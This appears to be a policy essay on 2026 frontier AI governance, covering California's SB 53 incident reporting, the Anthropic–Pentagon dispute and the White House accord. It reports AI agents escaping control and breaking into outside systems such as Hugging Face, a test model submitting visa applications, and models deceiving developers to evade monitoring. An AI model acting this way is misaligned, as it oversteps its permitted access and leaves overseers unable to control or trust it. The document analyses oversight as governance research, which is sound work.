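SB 53 partly answers Pettit's objection to depending on a kind master, because it lets the state fine a developer that breaks the promises in its own framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework first and explain the change up to 30 days later. Precise promises also carry more legal risk than vague ones, so the law may encourage the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

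### Which incidents the state hears about

Every frontier developer, large or small, has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
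2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If an escaped model destroyed company data worth $900 million but hurt nobody, its developer would probably not have to report the incident, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. The developer would have to report the incident if the model also injured one person.

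This gap mattered within months, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. SB 1047 would probably have covered it, because that bill included cases where a model acted on its own in ways that raised the risk of serious harm, even if no one was hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

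A wider definition would not have guaranteed an early warning, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so the law depends on how well developers monitor their models. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) notes that METR and others told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing.

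### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027. It still differs from SB 53 mainly in having a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat offenders and a new office to oversee developers.

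| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | The state, with a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

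The EU's Code of Practice gives a developer two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A cyberattack can therefore be reportable even if it injures nobody, at least when the model is on the European market. The AI Office also receives fuller documents than the public does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments agree on the broad outline of frontier regulation but disagree on definitions and scope. Incident reporting is an example, since the same hack might have to be reported in the EU but not in California.

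### The first year of SB 53

The Carnegie Endowment study that Ziosi co-wrote, published in November 2026, calls SB 53 a critical first step. It says the law is mainly useful as a source of evidence for later policy, and that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The study also notes that one of its writers had since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves suggest that few people understand this field and that the regulator and the companies it regulates will often hire from the same group, though they don't discredit the study's findings.

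ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is harsher, pointing out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough". AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against writing safety standards into a statute, but it does not justify telling the state so little about failures.

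California's biggest action against a frontier developer relied on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. It describes a two-and-a-half-day attack by hundreds of agents and alleges that other agents reached foreign governments' health databases. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

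According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says it could not get the details because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the allegations. If OpenAI is right that the problem is common, that is a reason to require comparable reports from every developer. An ordinary reporting duty could have produced the details within weeks, faster than subpoenas.

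The penalties are also small. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the law's threshold for a large developer, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

The public learns less than the state does because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, but only from January 2027, so SB 53 required no official count of incidents in its first year.

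### Employees who see a danger

The state does little checking of its own, so it depends on employees to report problems. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee every month, and share the reports with directors each quarter, except any director the employee has accused.

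"Covered" employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who notices that a model has been probing other companies' networks might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation, but many of the gravest dangers in AI may not involve breaking any law. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or, oddly, the Office of Emergency Services.

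### The findings of December 2026

Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product can take longer than the age of the universe. Someone who found a shortcut could read private messages or forge the digital signatures that show who sent them.

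On 2 December, three US agencies announced that "American SI companies" (SI stands for superintelligence) had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate National Security Agency notice issued the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and three days later the government and the companies coordinated their statements to calm investors, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026).

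Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in their joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods approved by the US standards agency NIST to withstand quantum computers. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and urged everyone to move to the newer standards.

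Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication endangered nobody. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on, which is a good reason to treat them differently.

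### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security has a long-standing custom for such cases, called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells whoever can repair the flaw, gives them a deadline and publishes the details once it has passed. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. The deadline matters because a company that faces no publicity may leave the flaw unfixed.

In one 2017 cryptography case, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips made by the German company Infineon generated weak keys. They told Infineon in February, and Estonia, whose national identity cards used the chips, learned of the flaw at the end of August. The researchers published their findings in October. In November, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards until their holders updated them.

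The December findings fit this custom badly, because no single manufacturer can repair mathematics. Every bank, hospital and browser maker that uses a weak algorithm has to replace it, which may take years. Attackers can also copy encrypted data now and read it once they learn how. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca describes the danger. Data is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years until its owner switches > years until attackers can break the encryption

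Take a hospital whose records must stay secret for ten years, and suppose that attackers will find the weakness by themselves in eight:

- **No warning.** The hospital switches after four years. The last records it encrypts the old way stay sensitive until year 14, and attackers can read them from year eight, so they are exposed for six years.
- **A warning without the method.** The hospital switches after one year. Its last vulnerable records stay sensitive until year 11 and are exposed for three years.
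- **Immediate publication of the method.** The hospital still switches after one year, but attackers can read those last records for all ten years.

On these figures, the companies' approach is the best of the three. One drawback, which the example leaves out, is that rival researchers also learn from a warning that there is something to find. The approach also needs a time limit, because the reason for keeping the method secret weakens as people finish switching. The companies announced no date for publishing it.

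Secrecy without a deadline can last for years. In 1974, researchers at IBM discovered a powerful technique for breaking ciphers and, at the NSA's request, kept it quiet. IBM designed its own cipher, which became the American standard, to resist the technique. The Japanese telephone company NTT later released a cipher that the technique could break. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990. IBM's silence protected American systems but left foreign designers unaware of a weakness that IBM knew how to avoid.

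### The H5N1 flu papers

Biologists had a more public argument over a similar problem in 2011. Two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. While the journals *Science* and *Nature* were considering the papers, the government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts.

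In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals waited while officials looked for a way to share the details only with scientists who needed them, but the officials found no workable system. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised papers and new evidence that knowing the mutations could help countries spot a dangerous strain. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had meanwhile insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his paper abroad.

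The board got involved after the teams had already made the viruses, and it could only advise. But the public knew who its members were, what they recommended, why they changed their minds and how many disagreed. Anthropic, OpenAI and the government have not described a similar panel for the cryptography findings.

The companies have a better reason for withholding their methods than the flu researchers had. Health officials wanted the list of mutations so that they could recognise a dangerous virus, whereas a bank can replace weak encryption without knowing how to break it. But the bank needs to know which encryption is weak, and the companies withheld that too. The H5N1 precedent offers less support for withholding that information.

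### What each audience needs to know

The public authority that supervises developers has the strongest claim to full information, including secrets, and a statute should specify what it receives. If the company decides what to report, it also decides what the regulator can object to. SB 53 would not have required the companies to report the cryptography findings, because nobody had used them to do harm. The US government learned of the findings because the companies chose to share them.

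Which part of a government receives the findings also matters. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, so it might prefer that some weaknesses stay unrepaired. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until hackers stole its code for exploiting the flaw. In 2017, criminals used that code in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. A civilian body such as NIST, which does no spying, should therefore receive cryptography findings like these at the same time as the NSA.

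Evaluators need enough access to check what companies claim. In cryptography, they may be able to do this without learning the method. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a full attack that runs in a few hours is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. An evaluator could also generate a new key pair, give the company only the public key and ask for the secret key. A correct answer would prove that the attack works without revealing how. Attacks that only save some time are harder to check and may require experts to read the reasoning. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), and this is much better evidence than the companies' word alone.

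SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to accept evaluators chosen by the state. A company that redacts a published document must explain why and keep the full version for five years, so a state-appointed evaluator could compare the two versions. California would have to pass another law to create that role.

People and organisations directly threatened by a danger should hear about it early, because they can act on it. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell organisations that its model attacked them, although data-breach laws sometimes do. In the cryptography case, the companies that maintain browsers and payment systems need to know which algorithm to replace first. Telling them in confidence would increase the chance of a leak, but security teams routinely accept that risk, as the researchers did with Infineon and Estonia.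 The joint statement mentions only the US government as a recipient.

The public needs to know how serious a problem is, who has checked it, what the authorities are doing and when they will say more, though it has no use for the attack code itself. Without these facts, voters cannot tell whether officials were prudent or merely deferred to the companies. California's anonymised incident reports have the same gap. Combining the figures protects companies that report honestly, but it also prevents customers from avoiding a developer that keeps losing control of its models.

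### Trade secrets, security and free speech

Companies may fairly object that rivals will read whatever they publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a statute that let the government release pesticide makers' health and safety data. It held that a company that submitted data after Congress had announced those terms could not claim that disclosure took its property without payment. A legislature can therefore make openness about safety a condition of selling a product, provided it says so in advance. SB 53 is less strict, since it lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. That exception is reasonable for training methods but hard to justify for the number of times a model has escaped.

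Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, but it applies to different information. A description of how agents broke out of a test environment could help someone repeat the escape, while the date, the victim and the amount of damage usually could not. Companies and officials also have an interest in calling an embarrassing fact dangerous, so someone independent should review what they withhold. The White House has not published its framework for reviewing new models either, which makes such an independent review harder to find at the federal level.

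Free speech protections limit a government's power to compel disclosure as well as its power to forbid it. A state may generally require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech. An AI company might similarly argue that SB 53 forces it to give opinions about speculative disasters. It would have a weaker case against a duty to report incidents, because those reports are factual.

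Forbidding publication is harder still. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case when another publication printed similar material. An order forbidding Anthropic or OpenAI to publish their mathematics would probably face a serious constitutional challenge. Close consultation kept the findings unpublished without an order that a court could review. The companies give sound reasons of their own for withholding them, but they were also dealing with a government that had made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

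### Who controlled the information

In California, elected legislators decided what developers must disclose. Developers still write the rules they disclose and make the initial decisions about which incidents qualify and what to redact. A statute is a much better basis for the government's role than any basis for the June order against Anthropic. The attorney general can sue, courts can strike the law down, and Congress can replace it with a federal one. California's voters can also change it, but many people at risk live elsewhere, such as the patients whose records OpenAI's agents allegedly reached in a foreign government's database.

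Two companies and a group of federal officials settled the cryptography question in private. The companies had the authority to decide because they owned their research and no law required them to publish it. The officials had a general duty to protect national security but, as far as the public knows, no statutory guidance on how to weigh secrecy against a warning. Withholding the findings was a defensible first step because, unlike publication, it can be reversed. Either company could still publish, Congress could demand a closed briefing, and any outside mathematician who found the same weaknesses could publish them without permission.

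Almost everyone who uses the internet bears the risk in the meantime, but some can protect themselves more easily than others. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones earlier. They know which of their systems use the weak algorithms, while a hospital in Brazil doesn't know which of its own do, so it has to replace everything or guess.

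## Permitted uses: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A developer can also reduce danger by limiting what customers do with a model. Most developers do this through a usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do. These limits are safety decisions too, and they usually target criminals or careless businesses. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the American military's use of Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security.

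### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

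That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put such a term in every AI services contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Hegseth said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

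Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases. According to DW, Amodei also said that AI was not yet reliable enough to power deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control.

The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

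OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to independently control autonomous weapons. The weapons clause applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters, which would give it more technical control than Anthropic had. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Anthropic later published his apology for the memo.

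### Elected officials and military decisions

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". He is right about individual operations. Voters could not remove a company's executives for wrongly approving or blocking a strike, and soldiers might die while waiting for an answer. The Pentagon says that Anthropic came close to asking for this power in December 2025, when it suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. Anthropic says it has never wanted a role in operational decisions and that its limits concern only broad areas of use. A fixed limit is much easier to defend than deciding exceptions by phone, because officials know about the limit before they sign a contract and can plan around it.

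The government's argument is weaker when it relies on the word "lawful" to protect the public. In the contract talks, Amodei argued that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can already buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to study one person's records. Studying all 340 million Americans would take 170,000 analysts a year, at 2,000 hours each. If a model could do the same work for ten cents a person, it would cost $34 million. The law might treat both projects alike, but until recently only the cost of labour made surveillance on this scale impractical.

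There is also little law on autonomous weapons. No American statute bans them. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a defense secretary can change that policy.

According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, accepting the limits would have changed little in practice, though officials could still object to a supplier setting them. A stated intention gives the public weak protection because the Pentagon could change it, just as Pettit's kind master could stop being kind.

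### What Anthropic knows about Claude

Anthropic has different reasons for its two limits. The weapons limit is mainly about reliability, which the company can measure. Its staff know how Claude fails, so on Raz's account of authority the Pentagon has good reason to take their warning seriously. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it and knows far more about weapons than Anthropic does. If thorough tests showed that a system made fewer deadly mistakes than soldiers do, this argument for the limit would no longer hold.

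Better technology would not remove the objection to mass surveillance, because a more reliable model would make it more effective. Anthropic's limit on this use depends on a judgement about how a democracy should treat its citizens, which its engineers have no special authority to make. They can still decline to take part, just as a company may refuse to build or sell a product, but they would need such authority to decide the matter for the whole country.

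### Contract terms and technical control

A company that refuses to sell leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. A contract term goes further because it restricts what a public body does with the product, but it applies only if officials agree to it. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, so it would have had to learn of a breach from someone else and then go to court or end the contract. Technical control would give a company much more power, since it could block a use without persuading anyone.

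The Pentagon defended the designation largely by claiming that Anthropic had this kind of control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with the company, wrote in a memo on 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The judge in California, Rita Lin, found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a version of Claude once the military has installed it. Michael repeated the shutdown claim in a declaration to the court on 17 March but left it out of another declaration a week later.

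The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. This is harder to rule out, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks and testers may not notice. At a hearing in May, a judge in a second case worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that concern applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its rivals'. The judge's concern also supports Anthropic's weapons limit, because a model too unpredictable for military software is a poor choice for deciding whom to kill.

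In June, Trump signed a memo that addressed the problem of control more directly. It required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The rule covers every supplier and leaves them free to argue about contract terms. But a supplier that found a dangerous fault might have to wait for permission to fix it.

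### Choosing another supplier or punishing a refusal

The Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked statute instead of the ordinary procurement process. Hegseth's announcement went further and, read literally, would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that part of the order.

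Other evidence suggests that the designation was punishment. Before the deadline, a senior official said the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand", according to Scientific American. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with treating its maker as a likely saboteur. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

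Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled them illegal on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case covers an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a military system, which she read as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. She also found that Hegseth had skipped legally required safeguards. For example, he gave Congress no discussion of less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the regulations assigned it to an intelligence official.

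The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under a 2018 statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, in a decision excerpted at length in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had blocked government tasks more than once, and that a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. In his view, the president and the secretary had to decide how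 to balance that danger against the danger of unconstrained AI choosing the wrong targets.

Lin had seen the same incidents differently. The blocked tasks she examined came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the overseas operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

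The 2018 statute covers suppliers that might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that "manipulate" could mean any kind of control, such as turning a doorknob. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the word in light of the sabotage and malicious tampering listed beside it. Her reading seems better, because the majority's could cover almost any supplier that openly restricts how its product works. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's own words support a narrower reading of the law.

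The courts also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's observation that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Lin noted that the two limits had also been in place for years without trouble, and that the Pentagon acted the day after Amodei criticised it publicly. The timing is consistent with both explanations, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the refusal and the criticism. The breadth of the February orders is better evidence, because a failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would end a contract but not why it would try to cut Anthropic off from companies' unrelated business.

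According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. The ruling does not overturn Lin's decision, which concerned the other statute and the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. By then a victory might not have brought back much of the work, since the Pentagon's chief technology officer had said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month.

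### When only one company can supply the model

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and the speed of the switch suggests that he was largely right. When several companies can do a job, one company's refusal may delay the military or leave it with a worse product, but it doesn't determine what the military can do. If only one company could do the job, it could veto the military's plans by refusing, and its contract terms would work like a law that no legislature had passed. The government's complaint about unelected executives would then be much stronger.

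Even so, a president could not take what he needed on his own authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress has authorized the government to use patented inventions without the owner's permission, though the owner can sue for compensation. The Defense Production Act lets a president put defence orders ahead of others, but it is unclear whether a president could use it to force an AI company to drop its terms or retrain a model.

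A monopoly in AI may also be brief. OpenAI roughly matched Mythos on one hacking test within three months of Mythos's announcement. Any power to compel supply should therefore require officials to show that no other company can do the work, and the power should end once another company can do it.

A supplier can gain similar power after the sale, even if it had many rivals at the start. If the military needs six months to replace a model and the supplier can withdraw it with one month's notice, the military would have to manage without it for five months. The supplier could therefore threaten to leave in order to demand new terms. A contract requiring six months' notice would remove most of that power and still let the supplier leave.

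The government has market power too. If every contract must allow any lawful use, a developer that wants to work with the military has to give up its own limits on use. That leaves Congress, the courts and the military's own rules as the main protection against misuse.

### What Congress could settle

Congress could decide directly whether the military may use AI in these ways. It could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to combine purchased data into profiles of Americans. For weapons, it could specify which decisions need a human and who must certify that a system is reliable. Those limits would then apply to "all lawful uses", and the Pentagon and Anthropic would have much less to argue about. If Congress openly authorised the uses instead, Anthropic could still decline to take part, but it could no longer say that Congress had not considered them.

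A statute could also state that openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage, and give an American company a hearing before the Pentagon designates it a risk. Classified uses would remain hard to check, but congressional committees can demand information about secret programmes, whereas Anthropic could not directly see how the military used the company's model. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European developer would also have to rely on its contract.

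### Who decided and who was at risk

Anthropic could decide which terms to offer because it owns Claude, and Hegseth's office gave him the authority to decide which terms to accept. He needed a statute to do more than turn down the deal. No statute authorized his ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and the courts disagree about whether one authorized the designation.

Judges could overrule him, but not always in time. Lin blocked the February orders within a month. The Washington court took more than six months to rule on the designation, and by then the Pentagon had replaced most of its use of Claude. Congress could have changed the law at any point.

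American troops would be in danger if a model refused an order or failed in combat, and other Americans would bear the risk of mass surveillance. Both groups can at least vote for the officials who choose the military's tools. An unreliable weapon might also kill foreign civilians near a battlefield, who have no vote in choosing those officials.

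## Industry rule-making: the White House accord and the planned standards body

The Pentagon dispute was about one company's terms for one customer, but by the end of September 2026 the Trump administration was also trying to settle how the leading developers should check their own models. It left most of the rule-making to them. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning a standards body, without government supervision, that would write rules for frontier developers.

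### The four layers of the accord

The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk (whose company makes Grok), and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

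Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of checks:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they should keep models from breaking into outside systems.
2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
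3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm assesses independently whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone else and make sure the company acts on them.

For example, engineers install an alarm that should go off when a model under test connects to the internet. The internal team triggers it on purpose to see whether anyone responds, and the auditor repeats some of those trials. If the alarm fails, the committee hears about the failure and asks who is repairing the alarm.

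The fourth layer could be valuable. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors who heard directly from the safety staff might have acted on those warnings. But independent directors are less independent when one person can replace them, as Zuckerberg can at Meta, where he controls a majority of shareholder votes.

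The accord addresses whether a company's controls work but doesn't limit how much danger may remain when they do. A company with a reckless risk threshold could therefore pass all four layers. The accord also doesn't appear to define an independent auditor or an adequate control, or to require a company to stop work while it repairs a serious fault.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Unlike a constitution, which grants and limits officials' powers, the accord creates no legal duties. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations, but promised to adopt them regardless. That wording suited people who disagreed about what should come next. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete.

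### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls.
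- **By 31 January 2027**, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of its board committee to review compliance.

The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the roadmaps should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that the companies should also publish a process for keeping their models out of systems they are not meant to enter.

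The timetable sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet every deadline without an auditor having examined a single model. The auditors may also start work a month before the standards exist, and each company will write its own standards. As with the Illinois audits, a good result would not show that the rules were strict enough.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The dates still have some use, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be embarrassing. Embarrassing a company over the September version would have been much harder.

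### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that met the companies in December, is responsible for the government's side of the accord. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the task force has no statutory authority. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He knows the FINRA model well from running the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic.

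The charter that the Force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first tasks. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord, and Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and other problems. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

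The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility", but the Force cannot fine anyone or order a model off the market. Other parts of the government can, or at least have tried to, so companies have some reason to listen. But companies cannot tell in advance which failures will bring which response. Anthropic may be especially wary because it would have to report its failures to Michael, who argued in March that the company might disable Claude during a military operation.

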